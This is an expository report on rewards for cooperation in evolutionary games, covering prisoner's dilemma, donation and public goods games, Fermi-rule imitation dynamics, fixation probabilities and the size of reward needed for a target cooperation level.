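# Rewards and Fermi-rule imitation in evolutionary games of cooperation

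## The games, the players and the kinds of reward

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population whose members play a game with one another and then change their behaviour according to their payoffs. John Maynard Smith and George Price launched the field in the early 1970s with work on animal contests, and social scientists later used it to model people who imitate each other. One of the field's oldest problems is explaining cooperation. A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit others, while a defector takes the benefit without giving anything up. Defectors therefore earn more than the cooperators around them. If players copy whoever earns more, cooperation dies out, although everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated.

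Rewarding cooperators is one possible way to promote cooperation. Whether it works depends on the size and form of the reward, who pays for it and how players decide whom to copy. Many models represent that decision with the Fermi rule, under which the chance of copying another player rises smoothly with how much more that player earns.

### Three games in which defection pays

The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R. If both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S.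 The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, because T > R against a cooperator and P > S against a defector. So both defect and get P, although both would have got more, R, by cooperating.

The letters T, R, P and S conventionally stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff. The "reward" R is what two cooperators each earn from the game itself, whereas the rewards discussed in this report are extra payments added to the game's payoffs. Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues (2007), in *The Shared Reward Dilemma*, warn readers not to confuse the two. Similarly, the "punishment" P is what two defectors each earn from the game, not a fine imposed on them.

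The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with only two quantities, b and c, where b is larger than c. A cooperator gives up c so that the partner receives b, and a defector does nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives 0, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with −1. Defecting gains a player exactly c, whatever the partner does. Theorists like the donation game mainly because of this regularity, which other prisoner's dilemmas lack.

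Suppose that 11 players each play this game with all the others, and that six of them cooperate. A cooperator meets five cooperators and five defectors and earns (5 × 2 − 5 × 1)/10 = 0.5 per game on average. A defector meets six cooperators and four defectors and earns (6 × 3)/10 = 1.8. The difference, 1.3, is the payoff gap g. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, give the general formula for N players:

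g = c + b/(N − 1)

The first term is the cost that the defector saves. The second arises because cooperators cannot donate to themselves, so each meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does. This second term shrinks as the population grows, and with 101 players the gap is 1.03. The gap does not depend on how many players cooperate.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of n members may put c into a common pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all n, whether or not they contributed. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) uses groups of five with r = 2 and c = 1. If three of the other four contribute, a player who joins them gets 8/5 − 1 = 0.6, and a player who holds back gets 6/5 = 1.2. Each unit contributed returns only r/n = 0.4 to the contributor, so a player always gets c(1 − r/n) = 0.6 more by holding back. Yet all five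 earn 1 each if everyone contributes and nothing if no one does. The dilemma exists when r lies between 1 and n, because each contribution then raises the group's total payoff but lowers the contributor's own.

That 0.6 is what a player would gain by switching. Imitators look at something slightly different, namely how much more a defector earns than a cooperator. When groups form at random from a population of N, Nguyen and colleagues find that the gap is

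g = c(1 − r(N − n)/(n(N − 1)))

With N = 100 and the numbers above, g is about 0.62. If the whole population is a single group, g equals the full cost c, because everyone receives the same share and the defectors have kept their money.

### Players who learn by copying

Classical game theory derives defection from players who reason about their own interest. Players in evolutionary models reason much less. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, explain that the same mathematics can describe successful strategies spreading because their carriers have more offspring or because people imitate the successful, which takes very little thought. Models of reward that use the Fermi rule adopt the imitation interpretation.

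Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, works with a particularly simple form of imitation. One player looks at another, chosen at random. If the other earned more, the first player adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise nothing happens. Now let x be the share of cooperators in a very large population. The chance that a cooperator looks at a defector is x(1 − x), and so is the chance that a defector looks at a cooperator. Only the poorer of the two ever switches, so the net movement between the strategies is x(1 − x) times the difference in average payoffs. Apart from the choice of time unit, this is the replicator equation:

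dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

Here f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. In the donation game, if the population is so large that the term b/(N − 1) vanishes, f_C − f_D is −c and cooperation can only fall. With c = 1 and b = 3 again, a population that starts with 99 per cent cooperators falls to half after about 4.6 units of time and to 1 per cent after 9.2. The average payoff drops from 1.98 to 0.02, although every player who switched copied someone with a higher payoff.

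Under the Fermi rule, the probability of copying another player is a nonlinear function of the payoff difference. Fontanari points out that the replicator equation then no longer holds exactly. It is still the usual baseline.

A fixed point of the equation is a state in which x stops changing. The states x = 0 and x = 1 are always fixed points, because nobody is left to copy the missing strategy from. A fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the population moves away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows that in the prisoner's dilemma, universal defection is stable and universal cooperation is unstable. A population of pure cooperators stays unchanged if no defectors arrive, but even a few defectors are enough to turn the whole population to defection. Because imitation alone cannot bring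 back an extinct strategy, models of finite populations often add rare mutations, in which players change strategy at random.

### The four patterns

In pairwise games with two strategies, the replicator equation allows four kinds of outcome. Traulsen and Hauert sort them by which strategy earns more against a cooperator (R or T) and which earns more against a defector (S or P).

| Pattern | Condition | What happens | Common name of the game |
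|---|---|---|---|
| Defection dominates | T > R and P > S | Everyone ends up defecting | Prisoner's dilemma (if also R > P) |
| Cooperation dominates | R > T and S > P | Everyone ends up cooperating | Harmony game |
| Bistability | R > T and P > S | Full cooperation and full defection are both stable, with a threshold between them | Stag hunt |
| Coexistence | T > R and S > P | Cooperators and defectors settle into a stable mixture | Snowdrift or hawk–dove game |
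| Neutrality | T = R and P = S | Neither strategy has an advantage, and every mixture is a fixed point | None |

(The first two rows are the same pattern, dominance, with the roles exchanged.)

Bistability and coexistence both have a fixed point in the interior, where cooperators and defectors earn the same:

x* = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P)

The two games differ in the stability of x*. With R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the formula gives x* = 1/3, which is a threshold. If the share of cooperators is above one third, they earn more than defectors and take over; if it is below, defectors earn more and take over. The outcome therefore depends on the initial share of cooperators, and a temporary push past the threshold has a permanent effect. Exchanging the payoffs of the two strategies gives T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. The formula again gives x* = 1/3, but now a strategy does better relative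 to the other as it becomes rarer. If cooperators fall below one third, they earn more and recover, and if they rise above it, they earn less and decline, so a temporary push has no lasting effect.

A reward that exactly cancels the payoff gap makes the strategies neutral. In a very large population, x then stays where it started. Neutrality is a useful baseline in a finite population, where chance alone changes the number of players using each strategy until one strategy disappears. A strategy that starts with i of the N players takes over with probability i/N.

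### Who pays for the reward

In the simplest case, an outside institution, which is not one of the players, pays the rewards. Cuesta and colleagues call such rewards "top-down" and mention parents, educators and governments as providers, using means such as prizes and tax deductions. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* that selection does not act on the institution, so it always pays and no rival strategy can displace it. This assumption removes a large part of the problem, because the money comes from outside the model.

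Players can also reward one another directly. In the same model, some cooperators are rewarders, who pay a small cost for each cooperator they meet to raise that cooperator's payoff. Plain cooperators receive the same rewards but give none. *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2010) classes them as second-order free-riders because they contribute to the public good but not to the rewards that support it. The rewarders' disadvantage grows as cooperation becomes more common. If a reward costs the giver 0.2, a rewarder earns 0.18 less per game than a plain cooperator when 90 per cent of the population cooperates, but only 0.02 less when 10 per cent does.

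A third arrangement is a reward fund, which players pay into voluntarily and which pays out only to certain players. In *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games*, Sasaki and Uchida (2013) let rewarders pay 0.1 each into a fund that grows by a factor of 2.5. Only players who contributed to the public good share the fund. In a group with two rewarders, two plain cooperators and one defector, the fund pays out 0.5, or 0.125 to each of the four contributors. A rewarder gains only 0.025 after paying in, while a plain cooperator gains the full 0.125, so the second-order free-rider problem returns.

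A compulsory levy, unlike a voluntary fund, avoids this difficulty. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) is about a game in which a group needs a minimum number of volunteers, who share a reward. The dynamics are the same whether the money comes from outside or from compulsory contributions by all players. If everyone pays the same amount, the levy lowers all payoffs equally and doesn't change the differences between them, and imitators respond only to those differences.

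### What form the reward takes

An institution can spend a fixed amount θ on each cooperator, however many there are. This raises each cooperator's payoff by aθ, where a is the efficiency of the reward. Efficiency is below 1 if, for instance, administration uses up part of the money, and above 1 if recipients value the reward at more than it costs to provide. The incentive stays constant as cooperation spreads, but total spending rises. With θ = 2, the institution spends 20 on ten cooperators and 180 on ninety.

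The alternative is a shared prize, a fixed total B that all cooperators divide equally, so each share shrinks as the number of cooperators grows. If B = 60, ten cooperators get 6 each, but ninety get 0.67 each. Cuesta and colleagues describe the result as a new dilemma, since the prize attracts players into cooperating until there are so many cooperators that defecting again yields the higher payoff. The whole population can share one prize, or each group can have its own, as in the model of Chen and colleagues, where an institution has a budget for every group of five. The total may also vary. *Emergence and resilience of cooperation in the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2007) contrasts its fixed prize with an earlier proposal for a tax-financed pool, which grows when the average payoff grows.

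Other rewards depend on chance or on a condition. In a lottery, one cooperator drawn at random wins the entire prize B. With i cooperators, each wins B/i on average, the same as if they had shared the prize, so a lottery can change the outcome only if players react to what they and others actually received rather than to the average. An institution can also reserve the reward for players who have cooperated repeatedly, or pay it only while cooperators are scarce. Chen and colleagues study a policy that rewards cooperators up to a certain level of cooperation and punishes defectors beyond it.

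### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of players in the population |
| n | Number of players in a group |
| g | Payoff gap: what a defector earns above a cooperator when there is no reward |
| θ | Per-head reward: what an institution spends on each cooperator |
| a | Reward efficiency: the payoff a cooperator gains per unit spent |
| B | Shared prize: a fixed total divided equally among all cooperators |
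| β | Selection intensity: how strongly payoff differences drive copying |

Studies of players on a lattice usually replace β with the noise K = 1/β, so payoffs matter little when K is large.

The original papers use the letter δ for different quantities. In the welfare paper by Nguyen and colleagues, it is the cooperators' payoff minus the defectors', or −g. In the paper by Nguyen and colleagues on peers and institutions, it is the amount by which one player raises or lowers another's payoff. Cuesta and colleagues use it for a rescaled version of the shared prize, Chen and colleagues for an institution's average spending per group member, and *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* for the total that a group's volunteers divide. The text below therefore does not use δ.

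## The Fermi rule and what it does to a population

### From choosing an action to copying a player

The formula behind the Fermi rule came into game theory with a model in which nobody copies anybody. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, studied players who live on a grid and play only with their neighbours. The sequel, Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993), describes the timing: each player has an alarm clock that rings at random moments, and a player whose clock rings chooses an action afresh. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, sets out the choice rule of the 1993 model, known as log-linear choice. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(β × the payoff the action would bring, given what the others are doing). With only two actions, a player therefore cooperates with probability

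1/(1 + exp(−β × (payoff from cooperating − payoff from defecting)))

Blume traces random choice of this kind to work by Thurstone in 1927 and gives three possible reasons for it: players experiment, their preferences fluctuate, or their reasoning is limited in ways the model leaves out. Other economists had assumed that players make mistakes with a fixed probability, but under log-linear choice, players make a mistake less often the more payoff they would lose by it.

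Five years later, the physicists Szabó and Tőke kept the formula but changed its inputs. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), a randomly chosen player picks one neighbour and compares their payoffs. The player then adopts the neighbour's strategy with the probability that the formula gives for the difference in payoffs divided by K, a noise level that allows for irrational choices. They chose the rule partly because it suited an approximation method they wanted to use. They did not derive it from observations of people, and only experiments can settle whether people copy in this way.

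Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, applied the lattice rule to a mixed population, where any player can meet and copy any other. They called the process pairwise comparison and named the formula after the Fermi function of statistical mechanics, in which β is an inverse temperature. When β is small (high temperature), players choose between their own strategy and the other player's almost at random, and when β is large (low temperature), they nearly always choose the one with the higher payoff.

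Blume's log-linear rule and the Fermi rule have the same mathematical form, but a player using Blume's rule compares two available actions, while an imitator compares two players and can only adopt a strategy that the other player already uses. Suppose that everybody defects in a donation game with c = 1, and that β = 1. Under Blume's rule, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the others do, so a player who revises still cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27, and in the long run about 27 per cent of the population cooperates. A reward that adds 3 to a cooperator's payoff raises that share to 88 per cent. Imitators stay at zero however large the reward is, because there is no cooperator to copy. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, make the inability to adopt an absent strategy part of their definition of imitation. Under imitation,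 a reward can therefore start cooperation in a population of defectors only if a mutation first produces a cooperator.

### One update

In *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, Altrock and Traulsen (2008) describe a single step of the process. Each player earns its average payoff from games with everyone else. A randomly chosen player then compares its payoff with that of a second randomly chosen player. The first player copies the second's strategy with the Fermi probability and otherwise keeps its own. If both use the same strategy, nothing changes.

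The table gives the probability of copying for payoff differences of 1 and 5.

| Model's payoff compared with own | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 higher | 0.622 | 0.993 | almost 1 |
| 1 higher | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 lower | 0.475 | 0.269 | 0.00005 |
| 5 lower | 0.378 | 0.007 | almost 0 |

At β = 0.1 a player is nearly as likely to copy someone who earns 1 less as someone who earns 1 more, while at β = 10 the player almost never copies the lower earner. A player copies an equally successful player half the time, so strategies that earn the same can still drift by chance.

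Now let i be the number of cooperators among N players, and let d be the cooperators' average payoff minus the defectors'. In the donation game without a reward, d = −g, and a per-head reward makes it aθ − g. Cooperators gain a player only if the first player drawn is a defector, which has probability (N − i)/N, the second is a cooperator, with probability i/N, and the first then copies the second. So the probability of a step up is

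T⁺ = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(−βd))

and the probability of a step down, from i to i − 1, is

T⁻ = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(βd))

In the earlier donation game, six of the eleven players cooperate, and each earns 1.3 less than a defector. With β = 1, the number of cooperators rises in 5.3 per cent of steps, falls in 19.5 per cent and stays the same in the remaining 75 per cent.

Dividing one expression by the other removes everything about the make-up of the population except the payoff difference:

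T⁻/T⁺ = exp(−βd)

In the example this ratio is exp(1.3), or about 3.7 steps down for each step up. Nearly every result about the Fermi rule in mixed populations follows from it, and it is the main reason theorists find the rule convenient.

### Payoffs matter only through β times their difference

Because the payoffs enter only as βd, adding the same amount to everybody's payoff changes nothing. Altrock and Traulsen point out that multiplying all payoffs by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. For example, a model with payoffs in dollars and β = 1 is identical to one with payoffs in cents and β = 0.01.

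A reward of 2 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the game's other payoffs and β. Suppose a reward raises each cooperator's payoff by 2 in a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and 101 players, where the gap g is 1.03. Cooperators then earn 0.97 more than defectors. At β = 10, a defector who looks at a cooperator copies it with probability 0.9999. At β = 0.1, the probability is 0.524, barely above one half. Whether the reward exceeds the gap determines which strategy has the advantage, regardless of β, but how reliably the population follows that advantage depends on the product of β and d.

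The same caution applies when comparing β between papers. Traulsen and colleagues sum a player's payoffs over all N − 1 games, whereas Altrock and Traulsen average them. Equivalent values of β therefore differ by a factor of N − 1, which grows with the population. With 20 players, a β of 0.01 on summed payoffs equals a β of 0.19 on average payoffs.

### The chance of taking over

Without mutation, a finite population sooner or later consists of one type only. Let φ(i) be the probability that cooperators eventually take over when there are i of them. After one step there are i + 1, i − 1 or still i cooperators, so φ(i) must equal the average of φ over these three possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Rearranging this gives

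φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = (T⁻/T⁺) × (φ(i) − φ(i − 1))

Each further cooperator therefore improves the chance of takeover by the previous improvement times the step ratio. The improvements must add up to 1, since φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. That fixes the first one, and hence all the others. If γ(i) is the step ratio when there are i cooperators, a single cooperator takes over with probability

φ(1) = 1/(1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N − 1))

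To get φ(k) for k cooperators, replace the 1 in the numerator with the first k terms of the sum in the denominator. Traulsen and Hauert give the full derivation, which works for any process in which the number of cooperators changes by at most one at a time. The Fermi rule makes the products easy to calculate, because multiplying the exponentials only requires adding the payoff differences. For large N, an integral can replace the sum, and Traulsen and colleagues used this to obtain the first closed formula that holds for every β and every starting number of cooperators.

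In the donation game the payoff difference is the same at every i, so the sum is a geometric series and the formula becomes exact and short:

φ(k) = (exp(βgk) − 1)/(exp(βgN) − 1)

With eleven players and g = 1.3, a single cooperator takes over with probability 0.044 at β = 0.1 and less than two in a million at β = 1. If payoffs had no influence, the probability would be 1/11, or 0.091. A single defector among ten cooperators takes over with probability 0.16 at β = 0.1 and 0.73 at β = 1. Even a new strategy with a large advantage often disappears early by bad luck.

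Altrock and Traulsen find that when payoffs have no influence, a single mutant among 20 players takes over or dies out after about 142 steps on average, but a successful takeover takes 760 steps, or 38 updates per player. To a first approximation, a small β changes the duration of a successful takeover only if R − S − T + P is nonzero. In the donation game it is zero, so a slight payoff advantage makes takeover more likely but not faster.

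### Three games with twenty players

Traulsen and colleagues tested their formula on 20 players in three games, which used the payoffs 1, 2, 3 and 4 in different orders. They ran 10,000 simulations for every starting number. The formula matched the simulations very closely, although the integral approximation is meant for large populations.

Their prisoner's dilemma has T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, which is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 and 2 added to every payoff. Over 19 games, a defector always earns 21 more than a cooperator. With β = 0.01 applied to these summed payoffs, ten cooperators take over with probability 0.11, compared with the 0.5 expected under neutral drift, and a single cooperator with probability 0.004, compared with 0.05. Cooperators have a reasonable chance only when selection is this weak. At β = 0.1, ten cooperators take over less than once in a billion attempts,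 and even 19 cooperators against one defector take over only about 12 per cent of the time.

In the stag hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1), cooperators earn more than defectors once there are more than eleven of them, and less when there are fewer. The replicator equation makes this a sharp threshold. With 20 players it is blurred, and β controls by how much:

| Cooperators at the start | Chance of takeover at β = 0.01 | Chance of takeover at β = 0.1 |
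|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

A temporary reward that lifts cooperators past the threshold therefore improves their chance of success, but guarantees it only if β or the population is large.

The snowdrift game (T = 4, R = 3, S = 2, P = 1) departs furthest from the replicator equation. Cooperators earn more than defectors when there are fewer than nine cooperators and less when there are more than nine, so the equation predicts that the two strategies coexist indefinitely. In a finite population, the number of cooperators fluctuates around nine until an unusual run of chance steps carries it to 0 or 20, where it stays. Starting anywhere from 5 to 15 cooperators makes little difference to the outcome, because the population first moves towards nine in any case. The chance that cooperators take over is about 15 per cent at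 β = 0.05 and about 2 per cent at β = 0.1. Stronger selection lowers this chance because nine is slightly closer to 0 than to 20, and a stronger pull back towards nine increases the effect of that small difference.

The replicator equation is still useful for such games. Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time to fixation under coexistence grows exponentially with both population size and selection intensity, so in a large population the mixture can outlast any period of practical interest. The equation then describes what an observer would see, while the fixation probability describes an outcome that may never be reached in practice.

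### Very large populations

When N is large, each step changes the share of cooperators x only slightly, and the expected change is the probability of a step up minus that of a step down. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), and the difference between the two Fermi terms is a hyperbolic tangent:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(βd/2)

The Fermi rule produces this nonlinear version of the replicator equation, in which one unit of time is N steps, so that each player updates once on average. The hyperbolic tangent has the same sign as d and is zero when d is zero, so cooperation grows, shrinks or stays constant under the same conditions as in the replicator equation. The two equations therefore have the same fixed points with the same stability, including any threshold between the strategies or mixture in which they coexist.

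The Fermi rule changes the speed at which cooperation spreads or declines. For small β, tanh(βd/2) is close to βd/2, which gives the replicator equation with its speed multiplied by β/2. For large β, tanh(βd/2) levels off at 1 in magnitude, so further increases in the payoff difference have little effect. In a very large population that plays the donation game with c = 1, cooperation falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about 184 units of time at β = 0.1, in 20 at β = 1 and in 9.2 at β = 10. The levelling-off also limits the effect of a generous reward. At β = 1, raising the cooperators' advantage from 1 to 5 roughly doubles the speed at which cooperation spreads, while under the replicator equation the same increase would multiply the speed by five.

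Chance adds a random term to this equation. Traulsen and colleagues find that its size is √(x(1 − x)/N), so it shrinks as the population grows but does not depend on β or the payoffs. A higher β therefore strengthens the deterministic drift relative to the noise. Finite populations can end up in states that the deterministic equation would never lead to, and they do so more often when the population or β is small.

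### Cooperation in the long run

With mutation, the population never settles permanently in one state. In *How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2011), the player chosen in each step switches to the other strategy with a small probability μ and otherwise applies the Fermi rule. If μ is tiny, the population spends almost all its time with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, because mutants are rare and each one either dies out or takes over before the next arrives.

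The long-run cooperation frequency F follows from a balance. Let ρ_C be the probability that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors, and ρ_D the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. The population leaves the all-defect state at a rate proportional to ρ_C and the all-cooperate state at a rate proportional to ρ_D. Over a long period it must move in each direction equally often, so F × ρ_D = (1 − F) × ρ_C, and

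F = ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D)

Fudenberg and Imhof proved that this is the correct limit as mutations become rare, and extended the method to any number of strategies. The calculation requires only the probability that a single mutant of each type takes over a population of each other type, so mixtures of three or more types can be ignored.

The formula simplifies further under the Fermi rule. The ratio ρ_D/ρ_C is the product of all the step ratios, and so F = 1/(1 + exp(−β × the sum of d over all i from 1 to N − 1)). When d is constant, as in the donation game with or without a per-head reward, this becomes

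F = 1/(1 + exp(−β(N − 1)d))

The fraction of time that the whole population cooperates, F, also follows the Fermi formula, with β multiplied by N − 1. Without a reward, eleven players with β = 0.1 and a payoff gap of 1.3 cooperate 21 per cent of the time. With 101 players, F falls to 0.003 per cent even though the gap is smaller, at 1.03, because a defector's advantage counts at each of the hundred steps between the two uniform states. The population is rarely a mix of cooperators and defectors, so F = 0.21 means that everyone cooperates about a fifth of the time. *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* uses the same combination of Fermi rule and rare mutations, which is common in work on institutional incentives.

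In a stag hunt, where full cooperation and full defection are both stable, the sum of payoff differences determines which strategy is risk-dominant. The risk-dominant strategy has the larger basin of attraction, so more starting points lead to it. Cooperation is risk-dominant if R + S > T + P, or equivalently if the threshold x* is below one half. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect then does better by cooperating. Blume reports that in several models of noisy choice, the risk-dominant outcome is the one that survives as the noise approaches zero.

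For imitators under the Fermi rule, the sum is (N/2)(R + S − T − P) − (R − P). In a large population its sign depends on risk dominance alone, but in a small one the last term can reverse it. In the earlier stag hunt, with R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is one third, so cooperation is risk-dominant. The sum for this game is N/2 − 4. At β = 0.1, a population of 20 spends about 65 per cent of the time cooperating and a population of 100 about 99 per cent. With six players the sum is −1, so defection is the more common state even though cooperation is risk-dominant.

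With two strategies, β can't change the sign of that sum, so it can't change which strategy is more common. This may not hold in models with a third type of player, such as cooperators who also fund rewards. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that the ranking of strategies can then change with selection intensity.

The balance also assumes that mutations in both directions are equally frequent. Fudenberg and Imhof stress that the ratio of the two mutation rates matters however rare both become. If defectors tried cooperation ten times as often as cooperators tried defection, the eleven players above would cooperate 73 per cent of the time instead of 21 per cent, with no reward at all. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies and ten players, who update by a different rule. One strategy is present 6 per cent of the time, but this rises to 87 per cent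 when its players mutate a hundred times less often. Most studies of rewards assume equal rates, and this assumption can affect their results more than it appears to.

Wu and colleagues examined how rare mutations must be for the approximation to match the true long-run distribution, for large N at a fixed β. If one strategy dominates, or if the game is bistable, a mutation rate well below 1/(N ln N) is enough. For 100 players that threshold is about 0.002, up to a constant factor. If the strategies coexist, the rate must be below something of the order of exp(−N)/√N, which for 100 players is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, far below any realistic rate of experimentation. The limit is so low because mixtures last a long time. New mutants arrive before the old ones have either won or disappeared, so the population is mostly mixed and the two-state approximation fails. The milder condition holds for all games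 only if selection is so weak that β shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The short formula for F is therefore sound for a per-head reward in the donation game, where the strategies never coexist, but risky for a shared prize, which can produce coexistence.

### Other ways to update

Some models use other update rules instead of the Fermi rule. In the Moran process, which comes from population genetics, one player reproduces with a probability proportional to fitness, and the offspring replaces a randomly chosen player. Fitness is usually a baseline plus β times the payoff. Proportional imitation is closer to the Fermi rule because it also compares two players, but the probability of copying rises linearly with the payoff difference. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) defines a version in which a defector who compares payoffs with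 a cooperator copies the cooperator with probability ½(1 + d/M), where M is the largest possible payoff difference. Under a third rule, players always copy whoever earns more.

| Update rule | Step down relative to step up (T⁻/T⁺) | Very large population |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi rule | exp(−βd) | x(1 − x) tanh(βd/2) |
| Moran process | Defectors' fitness divided by cooperators' fitness | Replicator equation, at a speed that varies with average fitness |
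| Proportional imitation | (1 − d/M)/(1 + d/M) | Replicator equation, at constant speed |
| Copying the better | Zero or infinite, depending on the sign of d | Same direction, at a speed that ignores the size of d |

Without mutation, all four have the same fixed points in a very large population, but they differ in other ways. The Moran process depends on the level of payoffs as well as on their difference. If cooperators earn 1 and defectors 2, and fitness is 1 plus the payoff, defectors are 1.5 times as fit. If everyone earns 10 more, the ratio falls to 1.08; if everyone earns 0.5 less, it rises to 1.67. An equal levy on all players would therefore make defection spread more strongly under the Moran process but would not affect Fermi imitators. Payoffs must also stay high enough to keep fitness positive. Both complications disappear if fitness is exp(β × payoff), because the step ratio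 and fixation probabilities are then exactly those of the Fermi rule.

For small β the choice of rule matters much less. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, expanded the fixation probability in powers of β. To first order, the Fermi rule, proportional imitation and the Moran process all agree once β has been rescaled. To second order the imitation rules still agree with one another, but the Moran process generally differs. All three share the one-third rule, which says that in a large bistable population under weak selection, a single cooperator has a better than 1/N chance of taking over if the threshold x* is below one third. This condition is stricter than risk dominance, which only requires x* to be below one half. In the stag hunt with a threshold of one third, the population cooperates most of the time in the long run, although a lone cooperator is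 no more likely to take over than under neutral drift.

The agreement holds only if players sometimes copy another player who earns exactly as much as they do, and if their willingness to copy starts to rise as soon as the other player earns slightly more. Fontanari's imitation rule fails the first condition because its players copy only those who earn more. Under this rule, a lone cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma has no chance of taking over a population of any size. Under proportional imitation, the same cooperator sometimes succeeds. Both rules lead to the same replicator equation when the population is very large, so that equation is not enough to predict what happens in a group of twenty.

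As β goes to infinity, the Fermi rule becomes copying the better, and an arbitrarily small payoff difference has the same effect as a huge one, as Traulsen and Hauert observe. A per-head reward just below the payoff gap then achieves nothing, while one just above it lets a few cooperators take over with certainty. Nowak and May's lattice model of the early 1990s used a stricter rule, under which every player adopts the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its neighbors. If everyone in a mixed population could see everyone else and updated simultaneously, this rule would convert the whole population to one strategy in a single round. On a lattice, it spreads cooperation or defection along the borders between clusters, and noise has its own effects there.

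## How large a reward per cooperator must be

### How a reward changes the game

A per-head reward adds aθ to a cooperator's payoff whoever the partner is, so R becomes R + aθ and S becomes S + aθ, while T and P stay the same. Without the reward, defecting gains a player T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector. The reward reduces both gains by aθ, so the outcome depends on which of them aθ exceeds.

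| Size of aθ | Pattern | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|
| Below both T − R and P − S | Defection dominates | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above P − S, below T − R | Coexistence | Snowdrift |
| Above T − R, below P − S | Bistability | Stag hunt |
| Above both | Cooperation dominates | Harmony |

Cuesta and colleagues mention these transformations before they turn to the shared prize.

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. Adding a reward of 1.5 to cooperators' payoffs produces a snowdrift game, in which half of a large population cooperates. As the reward aθ rises from 1 to 2, the stable share of cooperators rises steadily from 0 to 1.

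With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, defecting gains 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. The same reward now produces a stag hunt with a threshold of one half. Raising aθ from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 1 to 0. A few cooperators among many defectors can spread only when aθ is close to 2, but once everyone cooperates, the institution can cut the reward to just above 1 without losing cooperation. If it removes the reward entirely, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again and defectors can invade.

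In the donation game, T − R and P − S both equal c, so a reward that outweighs one gain also outweighs the other. In a very large population, the game therefore changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game at aθ = c, with no intermediate stage. The public goods game behaves the same way, because holding back always gains a player c(1 − r/n). In a finite population, the change comes at the payoff gap g, which is slightly larger than these amounts.

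### The reward for a given level of cooperation

With a per-head reward, cooperators in the donation game earn aθ − g more than defectors, however many cooperators there are. The step ratio is therefore the same throughout:

T⁻/T⁺ = exp(−β(aθ − g))

As before, ρ_C and ρ_D are the probabilities that a single cooperator or a single defector takes over, and ρ_D/ρ_C is the product of the N − 1 step ratios. Traulsen and Hauert show why: the first improvement in the cooperators' chance of takeover is ρ_C, each later one is the previous improvement times the step ratio, and the last is the chance that N − 1 cooperators would have failed, which is ρ_D. This gives

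ρ_D = ρ_C × exp(−β(N − 1)(aθ − g))

Putting this into F = ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D) gives

F = 1/(1 + exp(−β(N − 1)(aθ − g)))

To find the reward that achieves a target frequency ω, set F = ω and solve for θ:

θ = (1/a)[g + ln(ω/(1 − ω))/(β(N − 1))]

The term g cancels the defectors' advantage, and the logarithmic term is the surplus cooperators need beyond that. This surplus is zero for a target of 50 per cent and negative for lower targets, and it grows without limit as ω approaches 1.

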